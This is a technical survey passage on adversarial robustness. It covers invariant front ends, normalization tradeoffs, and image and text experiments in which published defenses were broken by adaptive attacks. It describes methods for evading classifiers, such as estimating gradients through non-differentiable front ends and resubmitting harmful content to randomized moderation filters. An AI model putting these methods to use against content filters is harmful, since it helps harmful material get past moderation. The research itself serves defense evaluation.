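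Networks described as shift-invariant often aren't exactly invariant. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a convolutional network that skips pixels between layers is guaranteed to be invariant only to certain shifts, even if the image wraps around at its edges. With five layers that each keep every second position, these are shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, found that the early layers of trained networks are nearly shift-invariant for some filters but not for others, depending on the filter's frequency and orientation. The composition rule for these layers again includes L_g.

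### Chains and mixed cells

A front end sorts inputs into cells, each containing all inputs with the same representation. If a(x) = a(y) and a(y) = a(z), then a(x) = a(z). So if a single step never changes the representation, a chain of such steps never changes it either.

One changed letter turns "bomb" into "comb", a second turns "comb" into "come", and a third turns "come" into "home". A front end that is invariant to every one-letter substitution must therefore give "bomb" and "home" the same code, even if the threat model allows the attacker only one typo per word. If the intermediate strings need not be real words, such a front end can retain only a word's length. The same problem arises for Jones and colleagues' word clusters.

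An image front end that ignores every change of one brightness step in a single pixel value must give all pictures of the same size the same representation, because a series of such changes can turn any of them into any other. Designers therefore rely on stability rather than invariance for small pixel changes. A stability bound allows each change to move the representation slightly, and these movements can add up, so two very different pictures can still have very different representations.

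Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, worked out the argument for software. They wanted to identify who wrote a piece of source code even when the writer may have disguised it, for instance by replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop. They place two programs in the same group if a chain of permitted changes links them, where each change can be followed forwards or backwards. A classifier is robust for every program in a group exactly when it gives all of them the same label. A normalizer ensures this by replacing every program in the group with the same member before classification.

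The guarantee reduces accuracy when a cell contains inputs with different labels. Suppose 1,000 messages fall into one cell, 950 harmless and 50 harmful. The back end receives the same representation for all of them. If it passes them, it misses 50 harmful messages, and if it flags them, it raises 950 false alarms. A deterministic back end therefore makes at least 50 errors, however much data its developers collect. A back end that flags messages at random with probability p makes 50 + 900p errors on average, which is never below 50.

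If missing a harmful message is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to flag the whole cell, even though this makes more errors.

Over all inputs, the best accuracy that any back end can reach is

Σ_C max_l P(C, l),

where P(C, l) is the probability that an input falls into cell C and has the label l. In words, the back end gives each cell its most common label and gets the rest of the cell wrong. Adding another permitted change can merge two cells. Accuracy stays the same if they have the same most common label and falls otherwise. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues call this loss the price of robustness.

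In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for symmetries such as rotation and reflection. In one of their examples, two inputs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 are mirror images but have different labels, so any classifier that ignores reflection gets at least 30% of cases wrong. They also show why a designer can't judge a symmetry once for a whole task. Turning a handwritten digit upside down leaves a 0 unchanged, turns a 6 into a 9, and turns a 4 into something that isn't a digit.

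Normalization can lose more accuracy than robustness requires when changes only work in one direction. Suppose program x can become either y or z, neither of which can change further. Harmful y makes up 45% of inputs, harmless z another 45%, and harmful x the remaining 10%. The normalizer has to put all three into one cell, because x must match both y and z, so the best robust accuracy after normalization is 55%. A classifier that labels y harmful and z harmless reaches 90% without normalization, because it is wrong only on x, which an attacker can turn into z. Monotone classifiers exploit such one-way changes, which are common in malware.

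Normalization can be well worth using when the permitted changes really are irrelevant. In the authorship experiments, it raised accuracy on disguised programs by as much as 70% compared with undefended models and 45% compared with adversarial training. Training took less than 12 hours, while adversarial training took more than 20 days. The attack searched through many combinations of changes but treated the classifier as a black box. An attacker who knew more about the classifier would do no better using changes that the normalizer fully reverses.

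### When invariance is itself a weakness

The accuracy formula assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, but an attacker can change it. If a filter passes the cell with 950 harmless and 50 harmful messages, a sender who discovers this can send 5,000 more harmful messages of the same kind, and the filter will pass them all.

Such a sender may not need to disguise anything. A canonicalizer that collapses every repeated letter turns "loot" into "lot". If the back end has learned that "lot" is harmless, the sender can simply write "loot".

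Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made this a general objection in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They looked for changes that should alter the verdict but don't, whereas most research on evasion looks for changes that alter it when they shouldn't. The same input can be an example of both errors. When a filter passes a harmful picture, the verdict has wrongly changed compared with a harmful picture that the filter catches, and has wrongly stayed the same compared with a harmless picture.

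To find such inputs, they built a reversible image classifier, which converts a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the scores of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the process backward. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The classifier was ordinary for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG19, a common network. A similar attack also worked on a conventional network, though the scores matched only approximately.

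Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these networks' learned blind spots to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using every feature that distinguishes two classes once a few are enough. A fixed front end can have blind spots too, and retraining the back end won't remove them.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reports that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable to such inputs than undefended ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the objection to certificates, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The model they tested has a proof that it gets at least 87% of the test images right even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4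 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they tried to turn one digit into another and asked 40 people to label the results.

On 100 images that a program had altered, the model gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the human labels on 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels on 12%. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model would keep its answer, but the right answer had changed in many of these images.

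Other defended models had the same problem. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended model agreed with people on 33% of the images whose digit had changed, while a model adversarially trained for that limit agreed on none.

A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255, and changing each pixel value by 8/255 would rarely turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large changes. But they found that even models robust to changes below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended model. They also cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 pictures reliably fooled people.

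A better measure of distance would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance under which every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a program could label any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. More recently, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) described a subtle assumption behind the standard definition of robustness, which is that a permitted change preserves the true label.

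The proof doesn't rule out partial solutions. If a designer knows that swapping look-alike letters never makes a harmful message harmless, they can build in that invariance without a complete theory of harm. The objection is strongest against broad limits like "any change up to 0.4", which nobody has checked for exceptions.

Excessive invariance is still a problem. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed CIFAR-10 pictures by a length of about 16, nine times the 1.74 calculated above, while keeping the model's original label. The model remained almost fully confident in every case, but a second, independently trained model recognized only 48.5% of the pictures. Adversarial training, input transformations and randomized smoothing (a certified defense that adds random noise) did not reduce the effect. The human evidence is thin, coming from a pilot study of only five people.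 The pictures also turn into colored noise rather than pictures of something else, so they are less useful for evasion than the altered digits.

### Symmetry and small changes

Invariance can also weaken a classifier against changes unrelated to the symmetry. Singla and colleagues give a simple example. One picture has a white dot with the value 1 and another has a black dot with the value −1, both on a gray background of zeros. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels, can separate the two by checking the pixel with the dot. To fool it, an attacker has to gray out the dot, a change of length 1.

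Now suppose the verdict must be the same wherever the dot is. The best linear classifier then gives every pixel the same weight, so it uses only the total brightness, which is 1 for one picture and −1 for the other. An attacker can cancel the white dot by darkening each of the d pixels by 1/d. This change has length 1/√d, or about 0.03 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and nobody would notice it. The invariance has reduced the radius m/L by making m much smaller without changing L.

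Singla and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide shift-invariant network learns the same boundary. Their experiments with real networks were consistent with this. On MNIST, they varied one network's shift invariance by changing how it treated the edges of the image. The share of verdicts unchanged by a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant versions were less accurate under attack. On ImageNet, the older network AlexNet was the least shift-invariant of the convolutional networks tested and the most robust, but it also differs from the others in many ways.

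But a front end can be shift-invariant without this loss. Suppose it outputs the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values. This sum is exactly shift-invariant, and it is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. To bring either result to zero, an attacker needs a change of length 1/√2, or about 0.71, however large the picture is. The weakness in the example came from combining invariance with a linear rule.

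Singla and colleagues found that a shift-invariant network was more robust than a network without the symmetry when the two classes consisted of waves of different frequencies. Attackers needed an average change of 0.27 to fool the shift-invariant network, compared with 0.13 for the other. When the classes consisted of random patterns, the shift-invariant network was less robust, at 0.03 compared with 0.11. Shifting a wave produces another wave of the same frequency, so the wave classes stay well apart. The effect of a symmetry on robustness therefore depends on whether it removes the features that separate harmful from harmless inputs.

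If a symmetry suits the task, it can extend a certificate. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, start with a certificate that guarantees the same verdict for every input within distance r of x. If the classifier is also invariant to a group of transformations, the guarantee extends to every transformed version of those inputs. For example, a laser scanner may describe an object as 1,000 points in space. Moving the whole object by one unit changes the input by a distance of √1000, or about 32, far outside a certificate with a radius of 0.1. If the classifier ignores such movements, the certificate covers a movement of any size combined with a distortion of up to 0.1.

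Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann later proved that this is also the right way to define robustness for a task with a known symmetry. They measure the distance between two inputs after aligning them as well as the symmetry allows. If the model has the same symmetry as the task, an ordinary certificate covers the larger set. They tested this on 3D models of objects from 40 classes, where the order of the points in a file doesn't matter. Two classifiers kept accuracy above 80%, and their certificates covered every reordering of the points.

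These results are compatible with those of Singla and colleagues. A symmetry extends whatever radius the classifier has, but it may also make that radius smaller. Schuchardt and Günnemann say their work is not meant to resolve such tradeoffs. The method also requires knowing the symmetry in advance. A filter for images of weapons could probably ignore mirror reflection, but one that has to read text could not.

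Wang, Uddin and colleagues argue that symmetry can also improve robustness to small pixel changes. They built networks whose internal features rotate or rescale along with the image, and tested them without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network with this property in all its layers kept 65% accuracy under a standard multi-step attack that changed each value by at most 0.01.

That limit is about a third of the usual 8/255, and the benefit faded as the limit rose. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise or other damage, an ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy under attack at a limit of 0.01. Adding a rotation branch raised the average to 13.6%, but adding a scale branch as well lowered it to 3.0%. At 0.03, close to the usual limit, all three networks were below 1%. Wang, Uddin and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable symmetry, the score is equally sensitive to small changes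 in every rotated copy of an image. All the copies then have the same guaranteed radius, though it may be tiny.

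## Image experiments with fixed front ends under attack

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a list of how fast the classifier's error would rise if each pixel value changed slightly. The standard method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, keeping the changes within a set limit. This works when the classifier's score changes smoothly with the pixels. If the score jumps or varies at random, the gradient may not show which changes would raise the error, and PGD can fail even when many nearby images would fool the classifier. Several fixed front ends initially resisted attacks because PGD failed in this way.

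### Transformations that hid the gradient

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) placed fixed transformations in front of ImageNet classifiers. They compressed images as JPEGs, reduced the number of brightness levels, smoothed away fine variation, or rebuilt each picture from small patches of other pictures. Their best defense stopped 90% of strong attacks when the attacker couldn't inspect the system, and 60% when the attacker had partial knowledge of it. Smoothing and rebuilding worked best, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the randomness of these methods and the difficulty of computing a gradient through them.

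Suppose, for example, that the front end reduces 256 brightness levels to 8 bands of 32 levels each, and the attacker can change a value by at most 8 levels. Then 56% of the possible values stay in their band whatever the attacker does. The attacker can push the other 44% across a boundary, and the front end then moves them by 32 levels, at least four times as far as the attacker did. The gradient doesn't help PGD find these values, because a tiny change almost never crosses a boundary and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, but an attacker who knows where the boundaries are can find them without it.

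*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that attackers can usually get around a front end that has no useful gradient. They run the real front end but estimate the gradient from a smooth stand-in. A stand-in is easy to find when the front end is meant to preserve the picture, because its output closely resembles its input. If the front end is random, they average the gradient over many draws.

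Such an attack reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' defense to 0% by changing pixel values by about 1.3 brightness steps (root mean square). The same paper examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the second at about half the usual limit on pixel changes.

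### A front end modeled on the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The better a classifier's internal responses predicted those of the neurons, the more accurate it was under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. They therefore built the VOneBlock, a front end that imitates this area.

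The VOneBlock begins with 512 channels of Gabor filters, which are short bursts of a wave, much like the Morlet wavelets in a scattering network. A program draws their sizes, directions and frequencies at random from distributions measured in primates, then keeps them fixed. Half of the channels imitate "simple cells" and keep only positive responses. The other half imitate "complex cells", which combine two filters a quarter of a cycle apart into a single strength, as the modulus does in scattering. The VOneBlock then adds random noise to every response, with a variance that grows with the response, because real neurons fire irregularly. The noise stays on after training, so the same picture gives a slightly different representation each time. A trained layer compresses the result and passes it to an ordinary network.

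On ImageNet, adding the VOneBlock to ResNet50, a widely used network, raised average accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet50 reached 52.3%, but its accuracy on clean images was 62.4%, compared with 71.7% for the VOneBlock version. The VOneBlock thus seemed to give almost the same protection without adversarial training and with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

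However, the attacks behind these averages were very weak. When Dapello and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value, they used limits of 1/1020 and 1/255, or a quarter of a brightness step and one full step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it couldn't hold the smaller change. At one step, the VOneBlock network still classified about 30% of images correctly, while the ordinary network was close to guessing, at about 1%. At four steps, the VOneBlock network was close to guessing too. The VOneBlock made the attacker's job harder, but the changes in this range were all practically invisible.

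### Scattering and noise on CIFAR-10

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) tested the VOneBlock against stronger attacks and asked whether a scattering network could replace it. They used CIFAR-10 and the usual limit of 8/255, which is 8 to 32 times the limits in the earlier study. They replaced the first layer of a small three-layer convolutional network with either a VOneBlock or a standard scattering network, and trained the rest on ordinary images. In the scattering version, they added Gaussian noise to the coefficients and tuned only the noise's standard deviation. For comparison, they also trained the small network adversarially without a fixed front end.

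PGD took 20 steps and averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at each step. Su and Kempe also ran the version of AutoAttack, the standard attack suite, for randomized models. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier got right.

| First layer | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | None | 76.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Scattering | 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
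| Scattering | 0.15 | 50.8 | 24.0 | 41.4 |
| Scattering | 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Scattering | 0.35 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
| VOneBlock filters | None | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| VOneBlock filters | VOneBlock noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Random fixed filters | None | 68.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Random fixed filters | VOneBlock noise | 68.3 | 0.07 | 11.3 |
| Learned, adversarially trained | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

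Without noise, scattering had the highest accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy fell to about 0.04% under PGD attack. Mallat's stability proof still holds for this front end, but it doesn't limit how sensitive the learned layers are to small changes in their input.

With scattering, noise of 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. The VOneBlock reached 9.5% under PGD at a similar clean accuracy. Adversarial training reached 31.5%, with slightly higher clean accuracy than scattering with noise. Su and Kempe concluded that the VOneBlock is only slightly robust at the usual perturbation limit, and that it had matched adversarial training earlier because the attack was weakened.

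### Why the stronger attack gave higher scores

AutoAttack is meant to be at least as strong as PGD, so accuracy under it should be no higher. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 26.2% under AutoAttack and 31.5% under PGD. But for scattering with noise of 0.1, accuracy was almost twice as high under AutoAttack as under PGD.

Su and Kempe tested 14 combinations of filters and noise, including some that the table omits, and accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in all of them, but lower in the four classifiers without noise. The clearest case is the classifier with VOneBlock filters and Gaussian noise of 0.2, which scored 5.6% under AutoAttack and 0.00% under PGD. The 5.6% can't reflect robustness, because PGD found changes within the limit that fooled the classifier on practically every image.

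Each attacked accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest one is the tightest bound. For scattering with noise of 0.1, this is the PGD figure of 20.7%, and for the adversarially trained network it is the AutoAttack figure of 26.2%. The gap is 5.5 points, about half the gap in the PGD column. With noise of 0.2, scattering comes within 1.4 points of adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. Judged by AutoAttack alone, scattering would appear more robust than adversarial training, by up to 15 points. An attack built specifically for the noisy models might lower their accuracy further.

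The cause of the reversal is only partly clear. The standard AutoAttack combines several gradient attacks with Square, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that the version for randomized models leaves out Square and uses only gradient attacks, so it has no fallback when gradients are misleading. But this does not explain why PGD did better, because PGD is also a gradient attack. Averaging does not explain it either, since PGD averaged over 10 random draws and this version of AutoAttack normally averages over 20.

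Boytsov and colleagues found a case where AutoAttack overestimated robustness even more. They put a small learned network in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The network's output was nearly identical to its input, so it can't have removed much of the attacker's change. They then built a system that picked one of three such classifiers at random for each query. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the system kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's randomized version with Square added back, but an attack that ignored the front end lowered this to 18.2%. This front end was learned rather than fixed, so the result isn't direct evidence against scattering. It does make a high AutoAttack score weak evidence of robustness for any randomized classifier, including those of Su and Kempe.

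### How much comes from the filters and how much from the noise

Dapello and colleagues removed parts of the VOneBlock one at a time and retrained the network. Removing the noise lowered average accuracy under their weak attacks by 30.6 points, to about 20.5%, only 4 points above the ordinary ResNet50. It also raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points. No other part mattered nearly as much for these attacks. Removing the complex cells lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and removing the filters for fine detail lowered it by 3.8. The NeurIPS organizers, who accepted the paper, also noted in their summary of the reviews that the noise helped most and that reviewers had some concerns about the paper's assessment of robustness.

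But noise alone wasn't sufficient. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, they got less than half of the full VOneBlock's improvement on a combined measure of robustness to attacks and ordinary image damage. They also found that a network trained with noise kept more than half of its gains against attacks when the noise was switched off during the attack and the test. So besides confusing the attacker, the noise pushed the later layers during training toward decisions that survive small changes in the representation.

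The results at the 8/255 limit fit the same account. Under PGD, scattering alone scored 0.04%, and VOneBlock noise after random fixed filters scored 0.07%. The designed filters did well only with noise of the right type. Scattering scored 4.1% with Gaussian noise that grew with each coefficient's size and 20.7% with equal noise on all coefficients, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Equal noise did not help the VOneBlock filters, which scored at most 0.05%.

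This comparison favors scattering in one respect, because the same nominal noise affected the front ends very differently. Equal noise of 0.35 lowered clean accuracy by 40 points with scattering, 4 points with the random filters, and less than 2 points with the VOneBlock filters. The scattering coefficients are probably much smaller, so the noise obscures more of them. Noise of 0.1 lowered accuracy with scattering by 20 points, but Su and Kempe didn't test the other filters with equal noise strong enough to cause the same drop. Their experiment therefore shows that scattering and noise work well together, but not that wavelets are better than other filters at the same effective noise level.

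A rough calculation suggests why the noise helps only up to a point. The scattering front end outputs 243 coefficients at each of 64 positions, or 15,552 numbers in total. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each number moves the representation by a length of about 12.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the nonexpansive bound lets an attack of 8/255 move it by at most about 1.74. The noise is much longer, but it spreads over 15,552 directions, and along any single direction it is typically only about 0.1. An attacker can concentrate the change in the directions to which the back end is most sensitive. (Some certified defenses turn noise into a proof, but neither Su and Kempe nor Dapello and colleagues claim one.)

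### Testing a classifier that answers at random

A fair test must at least average the gradient over several random draws, because an attack based on a single draw may work only against that draw. With the VOneBlock and a limit of one brightness step, averaging over 10 draws instead of using one lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%. In a test on 500 images, using 128 draws and a better step size lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%. Accuracy leveled off well above the ordinary network's 0.8%, which is better evidence of real robustness than a single low attack success rate.

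A tester also has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose a filter adds fresh noise each time it checks an image and catches a certain harmful image 75% of the time. A sender who can submit that image ten times has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. For a moderation system that allows repeated uploads, the chance of catching every attempt is therefore more relevant than the average catch rate.

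*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs that a gradient attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one who knows the whole model.
- Even unlimited changes don't fool the classifier every time.
- Random guessing finds successful changes that the gradient attack missed.
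- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Dapello and colleagues checked several of these. Larger changes to the images steadily lowered the VOneBlock's accuracy, eventually to zero, and attacks with many steps worked better than attacks with one. In Su and Kempe's experiment, 20 steps worked only slightly better than one. For scattering with noise of 0.2, accuracy was 26.2% after one step and 24.8% after 20. The adversarially trained network showed a similarly small difference, so this doesn't prove that the attack was flawed.

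Passing all five checks for gradient obfuscation doesn't prove that an attack works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as sufficient, although it misses some cases. They add that hidden gradients often account for most of the apparent robustness of noise-based defenses.

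### A multi-resolution front end, and two corrections

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the most ambitious recent claim for this kind of front end in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They reasoned that people see an object through a stream of slightly different views as their eyes move, whereas a classifier gets a single frame. Their front end makes four copies of each CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the smaller ones to full size and stacks all four. It also adds noise, shifts the copies by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes their contrast and color. They set all of this by hand, and only the network behind the front end learns.

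That network, a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, makes a separate prediction from each of several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that earlier layers often still give the right answer when an attack fools the final one. They combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which first adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate. It then uses, for instance, the third-highest score for each class, so that one badly fooled layer can't determine the result.

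They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit and without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure was comparable to those of the three best models of the time, and the CIFAR-100 figure was 5 points above the best. Light adversarial training raised the results to 78% and 51%. They also found that when an attack made the classifier mistake an image for another class, people could often see features of that class in the image. They took this as further evidence of robustness, since the changes that fool ordinary classifiers look like noise.

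Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the released code, which gave slightly weaker models than the unreleased ones behind the highest claims. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 88.9% without an attack, 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a simple PGD attack with 500 steps. PGD also beat AutoAttack in Su and Kempe's table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many steps helped PGD cope with the randomness, but that can't be the whole explanation for Su and Kempe's result, because their PGD took only 20 steps.

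Much of the remaining robustness came from CrossMax hiding the gradient. Zhang and colleagues prepared their attack on a version that took a plain average of the layers, and the resulting images cut the real system's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%. Accuracy was 10.9% when an image had to survive both this attack and a second one to count as correct. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding result was 13.6%, down from 47.9% under AutoAttack. The front end still gives some protection, since most ordinary networks score about zero at this limit, but the attacks removed most of what had been claimed.

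Zhang and colleagues also applied a test that could have exposed the problem earlier. They retrained only the model's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a close neighbor that the model classified differently. A sound attack should always find that neighbor, but the attack in the original evaluation found it in only 60% of cases. They also point out that visible features of another class in the altered images are not evidence of robustness, because this vulnerable model produced such images, as many robust models do.

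The critics also had to correct their own work, because a bug in the first version of their attack let it make changes ten times as large as the limit, which made the defense look worse than it was. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program that is given only the original images, the limit and the defense.

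Some later work on biologically inspired front ends has a different aim. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, put a model of the retina in front of the VOneBlock to help classifiers cope with common image damage, such as noise and blur. Such damage isn't chosen to exploit the classifier's weak points, so better accuracy on damaged images is weak evidence of resistance to evasion. In Dapello and colleagues' comparison, a network trained to resist image damage did best on damaged images, at 52.6%, but scored only 17.3% under attack, barely more than the ordinary ResNet50.

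### The current level of adversarial training

Su and Kempe's adversarially trained network is a fair comparison for their other small networks, but it understates what adversarial training can do. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a much larger network on 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. It classifies 93.7% of unmodified images correctly, and 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. In April 2026 it still ranked first on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than the 27–64% that *VanillaBench* measured for its selection of hardened models, and about three times the best PGD result for scattering with noise. Su and Kempe left testing scattering with larger back ends to future work.

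The highest-ranked CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench scores 42.7%. The multi-resolution front end appeared to beat this by 5 points until Zhang and colleagues tested it. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, so its ranking excludes front ends that depend on noise.

The gains from adversarial training require a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the program first has to attack the training images. Their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

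Bartoldson and colleagues ran experiments with networks and datasets of many sizes. From the results, they estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human performance on this task, which would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% however large the networks became, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats this finding. In a small study, people also labeled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a flaw in the test, which marks a classifier wrong for giving a label that fits the changed picture.

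A designed component could still be useful as an addition to adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 78% for such a combination, but they didn't release the adversarially trained models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the version without adversarial training. MeanSparse, which is listed on RobustBench, has been tested more thoroughly. It is an operator inserted into a trained network to suppress small deviations of internal features from their average. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' best model appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an adaptive attack then lowered accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the figure for the model without MeanSparse.

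## Experiments with fixed text encodings and character normalization

Invariance is often practical for text because a designer can list the typos a word might contain, or the characters that look like an "a", and give everything on the list the same code. An image front end, by contrast, can't usefully be invariant to small pixel changes.

### Clustering words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit to every word of a sentence. The attacker can insert a lowercase letter, delete or replace a character, or swap two neighboring characters, but the first and last characters must stay the same. "The movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable". That four-word sentence has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and the average movie review in their tests has about 10⁹⁷.

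Their front end replaces each word with a code, regardless of the words around it. To build it, they took 100,000 frequent English words and linked any two that share a possible typo. "At" and "abet" are linked because both can become "aet". "Abet" and "about" are linked because both can become "abot". "At" and "about" share no typo, so they are not linked directly.

The most stable option gives one code to all words connected by a chain of links. No typo can then change the code of "at", "abet" or "about", but the back end can no longer distinguish "at" from "about", which are both common words. At the other extreme, every word keeps its own code. The front end must still assign one code to "aet", which is a possible typo of both "at" and "abet". If it assigns the code for "at", an attacker can use "aet" to change the code of "abet", and vice versa.

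Jones and colleagues' compromise gives "at" and "about" different codes and gives each typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. "Aet" gets the code of "at", and "abot" gets the code of "about". Only the rare word "abet" remains vulnerable to typos, because different typos of it can get different codes.

To find such compromises automatically, they scored each way of grouping the words on two measures:

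Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of codes its typos can map to. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the word's position and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. Fidelity falls most when common words share a code. Merging two equally common words lowers fidelity about 25 times as much as merging two words with the same combined frequency split 99 to 1.

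A program starts with every word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most increases γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, and stops when no merge increases it. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gave the best robust accuracy on a development set of movie reviews.

Each cluster's code is its most frequent word, so the output is still a string of English words. This made it possible to train BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, as the back end.

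### Exact robust accuracy, and what it cost

Robust accuracy can be computed exactly here because an attacker can usually reach only a few encodings. If eight words of a ten-word sentence can each take only one code and the other two can each take two, a tester only has to run BERT on four encodings. Averaged over the six tasks, 46% of test examples had only one reachable encoding. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 encodings as successful attacks without testing them.

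The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six standard language tasks. The search attack tried only a few typos per word.

| System | Clean | Search attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | Unknown |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1 | 12.2 | Unknown |
| Learned typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | Unknown |
| One code per chain of linked words, then BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
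| Compromise clusters, then BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The compromise clusters beat the typo corrector by 36 points, even though the table reports robust accuracy for the clusters and accuracy against a weak attack for the corrector. The corrector's robust accuracy is probably far below 35.3%, because an attacker can search for typos that make it predict the wrong word. The clusters only need to give all variants of a word the same code, without recovering the word itself.

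The clusters lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average, but the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 85.0% on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. On MNLI, where the system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%, and robust accuracy was 62.8%. On RTE, a smaller inference task with two possible answers, robust accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing. Merging words may do more harm on inference tasks because inference often depends on a single word.

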